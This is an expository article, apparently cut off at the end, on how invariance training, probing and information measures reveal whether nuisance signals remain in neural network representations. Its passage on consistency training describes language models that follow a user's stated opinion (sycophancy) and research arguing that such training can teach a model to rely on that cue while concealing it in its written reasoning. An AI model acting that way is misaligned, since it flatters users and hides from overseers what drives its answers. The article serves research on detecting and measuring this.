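# What Invariance Training Removes from Neural Network Representations, and What It Leaves

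## Representations, invariance and the ways of training for it

A flower classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs the name of a species. Its builders rarely have enough photographs, so during training they randomly shift the hue of the ones they have, crop them or mirror them, while keeping the species label the same. After enough of this training, the network names a buttercup correctly even if someone has tinted the photograph blue. The early layers may have discarded the colour, or nearly all the layers may still encode it without it affecting the name.

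Colour information is often useful to people who reuse such networks. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) illustrates that flowers stand out less from their background without colour, though a network that relies on colour too heavily can misclassify flowers whose colour is unusual for their species. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an image network, without labels, to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of the same picture, and varied how strongly the alterations shifted the colours. With stronger shifts, the trained network's features carried less information about an image's colours, and a simple classifier built on those features got worse at telling flowers apart. When the team added a second training task, predicting how two copies differed in cropping and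 colour, flower accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2%. Some of that gain may come from predicting the cropping differences.

Training without colour changes does not always produce better features. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), it produced weaker features for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred everyday categories. On flowers, more realistic colour changes worked better than none.

A nuisance signal is information in the input that a network's builders want it to ignore, such as colour, the hospital a scan came from, the gender of a text's author, or a user's opinion included in a question. After training, the network may no longer represent the signal, may represent it in a form that is harder to read, or may represent it fully but not use it.

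### Layers, encoders and orbits

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, and the last layer outputs the answer, usually a probability for each possible label. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the *representation* of that input at that layer. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) write this as a function from the input to N real numbers, where N is the number of units in the layer. A photograph therefore has many representations, and a claim that "the representation" lacks colour means little unless we know which layer it refers to.

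Engineers often divide a network into two parts. The *encoder*, or backbone, turns the input into a representation, and the head turns that representation into an answer. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) divides ResNet-50, a common image network, near the very end, so the head is just one layer of weights plus a step that converts scores into probabilities. If h is the encoder and c is the head, the whole network computes c(h(x)) for an input x. Anyone with a new task can keep h and train a new head to replace c. The new head can use any information that h preserves.

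An *augmentation* is a random change t to a training input that designers expect to preserve the input's meaning. They can be wrong, since a hue shift that leaves a bicycle recognizable can make one species of flower look like another. The *orbit* of a photograph is the set of representations that the encoder produces from all the photograph's altered versions.

The word "orbit" comes from group theory. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, use it for the set of altered versions of an input x, Gx = {gx : g in G}, where G is a group, meaning a collection of changes that one can combine and undo. Rotations form a group, but crops do not, because no second crop restores the missing pixels. Networks are usually made invariant by averaging their output over the group. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) notes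 that averaging over a collection that is not a group gives only approximate invariance, though it can come very close. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses orbits to describe how a data point is generated in two draws, one that picks the orbit and one that picks a position along it. An exactly invariant function can depend on the orbit but not on the position.

If an encoder is fully invariant to augmentation, each orbit of representations is a single point. In real encoders, each orbit is more like a small cloud. Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, treat this cloud as the probability distribution produced by applying a random augmentation to an image and encoding the result. They point out that tight clouds are not useful by themselves, because an encoder that mapped every image to the same point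 would produce perfectly tight clouds that carry no information about the images. Training must also keep the representations of different images apart.

He and colleagues caution that the picture of orbits shrinking to points describes altered images and does not explain how training rearranges the representations of clean ones. That gap is widest when the alterations are drastic, as with heavy noise, and the network is later given only clean photographs.

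### Invariance of what

A function f is *invariant* to a set of augmentations if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every augmentation t in the set and every input x. Here f can be the network's answer, its last hidden layer, or any earlier layer, and it matters a great deal which of these is invariant.

If a layer gives exactly the same activations for the tinted and the untinted buttercup, everything computed from that layer alone is also the same, including the answer. Kvinge and colleagues prove this, and also prove that the answer can be invariant when the activations are not.

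*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a simple case. The input has two parts, U and V, and only U is relevant to the label. For the flowers, U might be shape and V colour. One network has the representation U, and another has the representation (U, V) with a head that does not use V. Both give the same answer on every input, so they have the same accuracy and training loss. No test of their answers can distinguish them, even though the first has discarded the colour and the second has kept all of it.

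Invariant answers guarantee an invariant representation if the head is injective, meaning that it never maps two different representations to the same answer. But ordinary training does not enforce this, and a head that reduces about two thousand numbers to about a hundred probabilities can easily give many different representations the same answer.

Kvinge and colleagues also found this gap in measurements. They rotated images by multiples of 45 degrees and separately recorded how much the features and the output probabilities changed. In networks with random, untrained weights, the features changed much more than in trained networks but the output probabilities changed less, so the untrained networks looked more invariant than the trained ones when judged by outputs alone. The team suspects that the outputs changed less because an untrained network is generally insensitive to its input.

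Invariance varies with depth within a trained network. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) applied small rotations, shifts and changes of scale to CIFAR-100 images and scored the invariance of each layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score rose from about 0.11 in the shallow layers to about 0.34 in the deepest.

They also scored *equivariance*, meaning how well a linear map M turns the representation of the original picture into that of the transformed one, so that f(t(x)) ≈ M f(x). That score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. When the picture changes, the early layers therefore change in an orderly way that rearranges the information but preserves it. A test of the network's output alone cannot distinguish information that a layer has re-encoded from information it has lost.

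### Invariance and independence

Researchers use the word "invariant" for two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is invariance as defined above, where the representation of a single input stays the same when the signal changes and everything else is held fixed. The second is statistical independence, which holds over a whole collection of inputs if knowing the representation doesn't help to guess the signal.

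Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define an invariant representation as one that is independent of the nuisance, and treat f(g·x) = f(x) as the special case where the nuisance is a group of transformations. They require a nuisance to carry no information about the task, so a flower's colour is not a nuisance when the task is to identify species, because colour helps to tell them apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call features invariant if they have the same or very similar distributions in two *domains*, which are sources of data such as one hospital or one style of picture.

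A small example from Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, pulls the two properties apart:

- The signal Z and another part of the input, U, are separate fair coin flips; the representation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.
- It is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z, yet flipping Z flips it every single time.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose an observer knows only that a yes-or-no output is "yes" half the time for each value of Z. By the formula that Fawkes and Evans derive, the share of inputs whose output would stay the same if Z changed could then be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. They prove that no set of independence tests can bound that share.

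Conversely, a representation can be invariant to an attribute and still predict it, even with ordinary data. If an encoder keeps only a flower's shape, tinting a sunflower purple doesn't change its representation. But most sunflowers are yellow, so anyone who can recognise the sunflower shape in the representation can guess the flower's colour.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor f as counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all z and z', where X(z) is the input as it would have been with the signal set to z. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label shapes the input, as a flower's species shapes its looks, such a predictor must be independent of the signal among inputs with the same label, but not necessarily across the whole dataset. If the signal is a tint, for example, shape gives no clue to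 it among sunflowers alone. This independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient.

The property a training method aims for depends largely on the available data. If engineers can alter an input at will, they can compare the two versions directly. Matched scans of one patient from two hospitals are hard to find, as are versions of the same tweet as a man and a woman would each have written it, so methods for signals such as hospital or author gender mostly compare distributions.

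### Where each kind of training applies its pressure

The simplest method is to train on labelled, augmented data. Every altered version of a photograph keeps the original label, and the loss compares that label with the network's prediction. The loss therefore constrains only the output directly, and affects earlier layers only through weight updates. Lee and colleagues argue that this training still pushes the encoder towards invariance, because the loss pulls all versions of an image towards a single vector representing their class.

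Contrastive training needs no labels. Its loss is low when two altered copies of one image have similar representations and different images have dissimilar ones. The loss is usually computed on the output of a projection head, a few extra layers discarded after training. As Foster and colleagues observe, the head can map two different representations to the same point, so the encoder that feeds it can stay sensitive to the alterations even when the loss is low.

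Domain alignment aims to remove signals such as which hospital an input came from. In Ganin and colleagues' version, a second classifier reads the feature layer and learns to predict an input's domain, while training adjusts the encoder to make that classifier fail. The method matches the distributions of features across domains at one chosen layer, so it needs no matched pairs. For the reasons above, this does not by itself make the representation of any particular input invariant.

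Adversarial removal applies the same method to an attribute of the individual input. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment, while an *adversary*, a classifier trained alongside the encoder, tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output vector. They call an attribute *leaked* if some classifier can predict it from those vectors better than chance, and *guarded* if none can. They test for leakage by training a new classifier after the encoder is finished, rather than relying on the adversary's score.

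Consistency training applies the idea of augmentation to language models. The change to the input is a *cue*, text in the prompt that should make no difference, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the clean prompt and is then fine-tuned to produce the same words when the prompt contains the cue. Activation consistency training instead penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, at every layer. The penalty covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, and not the cue itself, because matching activations at all positions led to erratic behaviour in early trials.

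Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that both forms also discourage the model from mentioning the cue, so it can learn to follow the user's opinion without mentioning it. Their alternative samples many responses to each prompt and matches only the rate of one chosen behaviour, such as picking the answer the user favours. If the model picks that answer on 40% of tries with the cue and 5% without, training pulls the 40% towards the 5%. The reward does not directly constrain the model's written reasoning or any internal layer, so a model could fully meet the target while the user's opinion was still readable in its activations.

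## What it means for information to be gone

Whether a nuisance signal is "gone" from a network depends on what we mean by the word. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- The signal is *absent* from a layer if the layer's activations carry no information about it. Nobody could guess it from them better than chance, whatever method they used.
- It is *unreadable* if the information is there but out of reach of a stated class of *probes*. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen representations to predict some property of the input, and the class might be all linear classifiers, or all networks with one hidden layer.
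- It is *unused* if a probe can read it but changing it makes no difference to the network's answer.

### Mutual information

The standard measure of how much a representation holds about a signal is *mutual information*. Call the representation R and the nuisance signal S. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, before anyone looks at R. For a fair coin flip it is one bit. H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains after looking, and mutual information is the difference:

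I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R)

It is zero, and the information is absent, exactly when R and S are statistically independent. This depends on the dataset, and invariance does not guarantee it. The encoder that kept only a sunflower's shape was invariant to tint, but its representations still contained information about colour.

Computing something from a representation R cannot add information about S. This is the *data processing inequality*, I(t(R);S) ≤ I(R;S) for any function t. If each layer takes its input only from the layer before, and one layer has no information about which hospital a scan came from, then no later layer has any either. But an earlier layer may keep everything that a later one drops, so someone may still recover a signal that is absent from the last layer by cutting the network off a few layers sooner.

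The inequality applies to whole layers. In a language model, the activations at one position depend on the activations at earlier positions in the layer below. A cue missing from the last position at one layer can therefore appear there at the next.

### Usable information

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to predict one variable from another. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the original, so the encrypted version has as much mutual information with any label as the original. In practice, a person or an ordinary classifier can learn almost nothing about the label from the encrypted version.

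Xu and colleagues instead measure information relative to a class V of allowed predictors. A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its log loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. Let H_V(S|R) be the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach when they see R, and H_V(S|∅) the lowest they can reach when they see nothing. The *usable information* is then

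I_V(R→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|R)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that the regression explains.

We can define Elazar and Goldberg's term "guarded" relative to a class of probes V. S is guarded against V if I_V(R→S) = 0, meaning that no probe in V predicts S better than a constant guess. For linear probes, there are exact theorems about when this holds.

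Computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is compatible with the data processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A probe may therefore recover a nuisance signal better from a deep layer than from a shallow one, although the deep layer cannot contain more information about it.

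The choice of V matters in practice. On three fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attribute with other families. The features mostly hid it from the family used in training, but the other families recovered more information about it.

### A sign hidden in two numbers

Suppose the nuisance signal is a sign s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network also has a random sign u, an independent fair coin flip, and it stores the pair (u, u·s). There are four equally likely cases:

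| u | s | Stored pair | Product of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | −1 |

Neither number alone carries any information about s. The first is just u, and the second is +1 half the time whatever s is.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. Neither number correlates with s, so training drives both weights to zero. The probe ends up predicting 50% for every input, and scores 50%. (By hand, one can draw a line that cuts off a single corner and gets three of the four cases right. But no linear probe has a lower log loss than the constant guess, so ordinary training does not look for that line.)

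A probe that multiplies the two numbers predicts s with 100% accuracy, because u·u·s = s. The mutual information between the pair and s is one bit, since H(s) is one bit and knowing the pair leaves no uncertainty about s, but linear probes can use none of that information.

Now suppose the next layer maps each pair (a, b) to (a, a·b). This turns (u, u·s) into (u, s), so a linear probe can read s from the second number with 100% accuracy. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit. Applying the same map again restores (u, u·s), and the usable information returns to zero.

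No invertible map t changes the mutual information between a representation R and a signal S. The data processing inequality gives I(t(R);S) ≤ I(R;S), and applying it to the inverse of t gives I(R;S) ≤ I(t(R);S), so the two are equal. An invertible map can still change how readable S is. A layer can remove information about S only by doing something irreversible, such as dropping the second number or adding noise. If noise flips the second number one time in ten, the best possible probe is 90% accurate and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits.

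The network may not use s even if the layer contains it. A head that only has to output u can take the first number and ignore the second. But a head that multiplies the two numbers gives an answer that depends entirely on s, even though a linear probe on the same layer does no better than chance. So a failed linear probe does not show that a signal is absent or unused.

### The same answers from different representations

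A network's answers cannot settle the matter either. The earlier example of two networks with identical answers, one of which had discarded colour while the other kept it, is a case of a general argument by Sevetlidis:

1. A training loss that scores only answers depends on the encoder h and the head c only through the combined function c(h(x)).
2. Take any trained network and any quantity q(x), such as the hospital a scan came from. Build a new encoder that outputs (h(x), q(x)), and a new head that ignores the added part.
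3. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every input, so it has the same accuracy and the same loss.
4. The new representation contains q in full. The old one may have contained none of it.
5. No measurement of the answers can therefore reveal how much the representation holds about q.

Sevetlidis uses the term *fiber* for the set of all encoder-head pairs that give the same answers. We can infer a property of the representation from the answers only if every pair in the fiber has that property.

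Step 2 is the most questionable step because it assumes that the network has room for q and that its design lets the head ignore part of the representation. This assumption fails if the head is injective or if a bottleneck is too narrow to hold q. Training may also favour some members of a fiber over others. Sevetlidis accepts all this, but argues that accuracy cannot provide evidence about the representation, so the evidence has to come from such constraints or from measuring the representation itself.

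He also carried out step 2 on real networks. He took classifiers for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of photographs with ten categories each, and appended numbers trained to encode how he had altered each picture (by flipping, cropping, rotating or changing the colours). A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the alteration rose from 59.5% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.3% to 70.3% on STL-10. Appending random numbers instead produced no gain. He then appended domain labels to classifiers for OfficeHome and PACS, two collections of pictures in four styles each. Accuracy at identifying the style rose from 66.7% to 100% on OfficeHome and from 94.9% to 100% on PACS. The predicted categories did not change in any of these tests.

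The jump to 100% was bound to happen, because the probe could read the appended label. The starting figures are more informative. The PACS classifier was trained only to name objects, yet a linear probe could already identify the style of 94.9% of the pictures. A linear probe could also recover whether a face was labelled male from a network trained to detect smiles, with an AUC of 0.949, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

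In another experiment, Sevetlidis trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background (water or land) as the nuisance signal. He trained the same architecture with several methods, ten times with each method, and selected versions with similar accuracy and loss on validation data. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which a network does worst.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Probe for background | Worst-group accuracy |
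|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Variational (noisy) bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Penalty for reacting to augmentations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |
| Contrastive training with labels | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.0% |

The penalty made representations move less when the picture changed, but the background stayed as readable as before. The bottlenecks made the background somewhat harder to read, but there was no sign that they improved worst-group accuracy. That accuracy varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 8 to 12 points, so I would not draw strong conclusions from the ranking in the last column.

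Sevetlidis appended the extra information himself, but ordinary training also leaves unused information in a representation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from the resulting encoder's representations of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When a similar encoder started from random vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

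In the simplest test, a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a c at a random position after the first letter, which was unrelated to the correct answer. The network got every answer right, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common label. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that a network uses the information. Smaller encoders kept less information about the c, which fits the idea that a network needs spare capacity to keep information it doesn't use.

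### Probing well

A probe that beats chance on held-out data shows that the signal is still present. Apart from sampling error, the signal's entropy H(S) minus the probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the signal and the representation. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the signal is gone, because a better probe might succeed. Anyone who claims to have removed a signal therefore needs to try hard to find it.

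The probe should be a *fresh probe*, a new classifier trained after the encoder is finished, as in Elazar and Goldberg's work. An adversary's own score is a poor guide because the encoder has learned to defeat that particular classifier. Trying probes of several sizes also helps, as the sign example suggests. However, Ravichander and colleagues tried probes with 10 to 1,000 hidden units per layer and found that extra capacity did not reliably raise accuracy. A large probe can also overfit when data is scarce.

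The held-out data should rule out shortcuts. When Ravichander and colleagues probed for tense, they kept the verbs in the test sentences out of the probe's training data, so that the probe could not succeed by memorizing a list of past-tense verbs. For the same reason, a probe that predicts which hospital a scan came from should be tested on scans of patients who are not in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address a different problem, that a powerful probe may learn a task itself with little help from the representation. Their *control task* keeps the inputs but gives them random labels, for example a random part of speech for each distinct word. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than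 small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it looked like the worst method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. This is probably because each word always gets the same random label, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its label.

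More recent work tailors the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers transplant them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

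For claims that information has been removed, a probe's raw accuracy on held-out data matters more than its selectivity, because a nuisance signal that only a powerful probe can extract is still in the representation, and someone else can extract it too.

Researchers can also train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation and check which properties the reconstruction preserves. This can reveal signals that nobody thought to probe for. But a decoder may fill in likely details from its training data, such as yellow petals for a sunflower, so unusual inputs make the best tests. If the decoder reconstructs a purple-tinted sunflower as purple, the representation has kept the tint.

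### Testing whether a signal is used

To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers need to change only that signal inside the representation and see whether the answer changes. This is easy in the sign example, because flipping the second number flips s and leaves u unchanged. If the head reads only the first number, its answer stays the same, so s is unused.

It is hard to change one signal in a real network without changing anything else. In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear probe for the signal, remove the direction that the probe relies on, and treat a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network was using the signal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this method can mislead even under favourable conditions.

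Suppose a representation has separate features for a person's gender and profession, and a linear probe can predict gender perfectly from the gender features alone. Suppose gender and profession are also correlated, so the profession features help separate the men and women closest to the probe's boundary. Training the probe to maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, will then give profession some weight because that widens the margin. The probe's direction will therefore mix gender and profession.

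Removing that direction damages the profession features, so accuracy can drop even if the network never used gender. The removal can also make a network that ignored gender start to depend on it. Kumar and colleagues confirmed these problems in experiments on synthetic data and real text.

Amnesic probing can also miss a signal that the network uses. In the sign example, a linear probe finds no direction to remove, so the test would not detect that the network uses s even if the head multiplied the two numbers.

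When researchers can edit the input freely, they can avoid probes. They run the network on two versions of an input that differ only in the signal, copy the activations at a chosen place from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. This requires matched pairs, which are easier to make when the signal is a cue in a prompt than when it is a hospital or an author's gender.

### Language models and the whole prompt

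In many language models, it may be impossible for information about the prompt to be absent in the strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, the final word or word fragment of the prompt. The result covers standard decoder-only transformers, which generate text one token at a time, if their components are smooth enough.

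The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights land with probability zero. The team rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. They then show that a gradient descent step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so the two activations still differ, with probability one, after any finite number of training steps.

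The experiments are consistent with the proof. Across six models, the team compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the activations at all positions of one layer. It works through the prompt from the start, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activations alone is possible in principle, but the team leaves an efficient method to future work.

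Suppose a model is trained to ignore a cue in its prompt. If the last-token activations determine the prompt, they also determine the cue. H(S|R) is then zero, and the mutual information between the cue and the activations stays at its maximum, however long training continues. Consistency training can bring the activations for prompts with and without the cue close together, but it can't make them equal. It can still stop a given class of probes from reading the cue, or stop the model from using it.

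The original proof assumes a standard prediction loss. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth losses, under mild conditions on the training updates. Neither proof covers training with low-precision arithmetic, and von Strauss's proof also excludes clipping large gradients, which is common in practice.

An injective model's activations can contain a signal that is unreadable in practice. If a prompt contains a large number, for example, the activations determine its prime factors, in the same sense that an encrypted message determines the original text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. That is right under their assumptions, but it also means that mutual information cannot distinguish a cue that a simple probe can easily recover from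 one that no practical probe could find, whereas usable information can. Injectivity also does not establish whether the model uses the cue.

The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Von Strauss proves that errors smaller than half the minimum distance cannot make any two prompts in a set coincide, while larger errors can. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, he found no identical activations at full precision or after rounding them to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few. The hardest pairs also became less separated as prompts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical activations after storing the models' weights in 4 bits, but that leaves the activations much finer-grained. Neither set of experiments used models specifically trained to ignore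 a cue, so they don't show how close such training could bring two prompts.

The result also does not cover image networks. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, and many image networks use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and is not smooth enough for the proof. The result therefore does not rule out an image encoder that gives a tinted and an untinted buttercup exactly the same activations.

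## Ordinary training on augmented data and the sensitivity left in its layers

Simply tinting the training photographs and keeping their labels may or may not make an image network discard the tint, depending partly on what the training loss rewards.

### What the loss asks for

Suppose an image x has the label y, and a random augmentation t turns it into an altered copy t(x). Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, write the usual loss as an average over altered copies:

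L(x, y) = E_t[ −log p(y | t(x)) ]

Here p(y | t(x)) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on each copy separately, which pulls the predictions for different copies together. Botev and colleagues compared this with a loss that first averages the network's raw scores over several copies, so a confident correct prediction on one copy can make up for a bad prediction on another. Networks trained with the averaged scores gave less consistent predictions, and with 16 copies per image they reached 64.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.0% for the usual loss.

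Neither loss refers to a hidden layer. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, worked out how pressure on the output turns into pressure on the features. They took a fixed set of features φ(x) and a head that computes a weighted sum w·φ(x). Let ψ(x) be the average feature vector of an image's altered copies, and let C be the covariance matrix that describes how the copies spread around that average. Expanding the loss ℓ around ψ(x) gives, to second order,

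average loss ≈ ℓ(w·ψ(x); y) + ½ ℓ″ wᵀCw

where ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss. The second term penalises variation between copies, but only variation along w, the direction that the head reads. Suppose there are two features, the head is w = (1, 0), and tinting a photograph moves only the second feature, from −5 to 5. Then wᵀCw is zero and the loss is as low as it would be without any movement, yet a probe can read the tint perfectly from the second feature.

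This analysis holds the features fixed, but a real network learns them along with the head, so we can only find out what happens in its hidden layers by measuring them.

### What training drops without augmentation

Training on unaltered images already makes some irrelevant information harder to read. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, to name one of these properties when the other two were unrelated to the label. Each training set had 3,430 images and included seven values of each property. They then trained linear probes to read all three properties from the upper layers of both the trained networks and networks with random weights. With seven possible values, guessing would score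 14.3%.

Probes could read a lot from the networks before any training. They read colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the picture). Shape was harder to read, and texture was hardest. The pair also used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified each of the two letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Probes on ResNet-50 reached about 25%.

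After training, probes read the labelled property more accurately, unless they could already read it perfectly. They read the irrelevant properties less accurately than in the untrained network, but still better than chance. In AlexNet, probe accuracy on the irrelevant properties was highest at the last convolutional layer and fell through the fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Accuracy also fell through those layers in the untrained network, so training does not account for all of the decline.

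The image probes were all linear, so some of the information that seems lost may still be present in a form they could not use. In a smaller experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Even when the feature encoded by one half of the string was unrelated to the label, a probe on the last hidden layer recovered a single digit from that half with about 80% accuracy.

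To isolate the effect of augmentation, researchers therefore need to compare an augmented network with one trained on the same images without alterations.

### Measuring invariance layer by layer

Two results from 2019 seem to contradict each other. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, trained a network of nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 while randomly changing the images' geometry, brightness and contrast. They scored each layer by

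σ = 1 − d(x, t(x)) / (average of d(x, x′) over other images x′)

where d is the mean squared difference between the activations for two images. A score of 1 means that the alteration changes nothing, and a score of 0 means that the altered copy is as far from the original as a typical different image is. They computed this for 10,000 test images with five alterations each, and found that the layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels.

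Dao and colleagues trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an augmentation and another without any. At each layer, they measured the average squared change in the features when the augmentation was applied to an image, then divided the augmented network's value by the other network's. Over ten runs, training with augmentation made all but the first one or two layers more invariant. Invariance increased most steeply in the first block of layers and in the final layer, which averages features over the image.

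Both results can be true of the same network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pixel distance between an image and its altered copy is 40% of the typical distance between different images. In some layer, the figure is 80% after training without augmentation and 40% after training with it. Hernández-García and colleagues' score would be 0.6 for both the pixels and the layer trained with augmentation, so they would see no gain over the pixels. If different images are equally far apart in the two networks, Dao and colleagues' ratio would be 0.5, so they would see a large gain. Hernández-García and colleagues did not compare their network with one trained without augmentation, so their result does not show that augmentation had no effect.

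Dao and colleagues' ratio has a different weakness: it is not adjusted for how far apart different images are. If training with augmentation merely halved every activation, squared changes would fall to a quarter and the ratio would be 0.25, even though each altered copy would be as far from its original as before, relative to the distances between different images.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, divide each activation's variance across altered versions of an image by its variance across different images. Without that division, convolutional layers had much lower variance than fully connected ones, so comparing raw values across layers would be misleading. On the normalized measure, small networks trained on wider ranges of rotations, shifts or changes of scale became more invariant, mostly in the fully connected layers, with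 occasional and smaller gains in the last convolutional ones. The augmented networks often scored as less invariant on an older measure, which is based on how often a unit's activation passes a threshold.

So augmentation can increase invariance even on a normalised measure. Hernández-García and colleagues may have seen so little increase partly because their network had only convolutional layers. Quiroga and colleagues did not find the steep early gain that Dao and colleagues saw, possibly because of the missing normalisation or the different architecture.

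More recent measurements also show a partial effect. Lin and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without random geometric changes. On their scale, where 1 means no change, the deepest layer scored about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. In a network that assigns every pixel of a photograph to a kind of object, the narrowest point scored about 0.18 with augmentation and 0.09 without. This network's output has to follow an object's position, so full invariance would ruin it.

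Augmentation also made the layers more equivariant, meaning that their outputs changed more predictably when the picture changed. In one early layer of the part of the network that rebuilds the full-size picture, the equivariance score was about 0.63 with augmentation and 0.44 without. One effect of augmentation is therefore to organise information about an object's position and angle.

A layer can also score high on invariance and still carry a readable signal of the transformation, because most of these measures depend on how far the activations move. Suppose a tint changes one unit by 0.1, while a change of species changes another unit by 10. A score like Hernández-García and colleagues' would be about 0.9999, but a linear probe could still read the tint if nothing else affected the first unit.

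### Learned invariance on unfamiliar inputs

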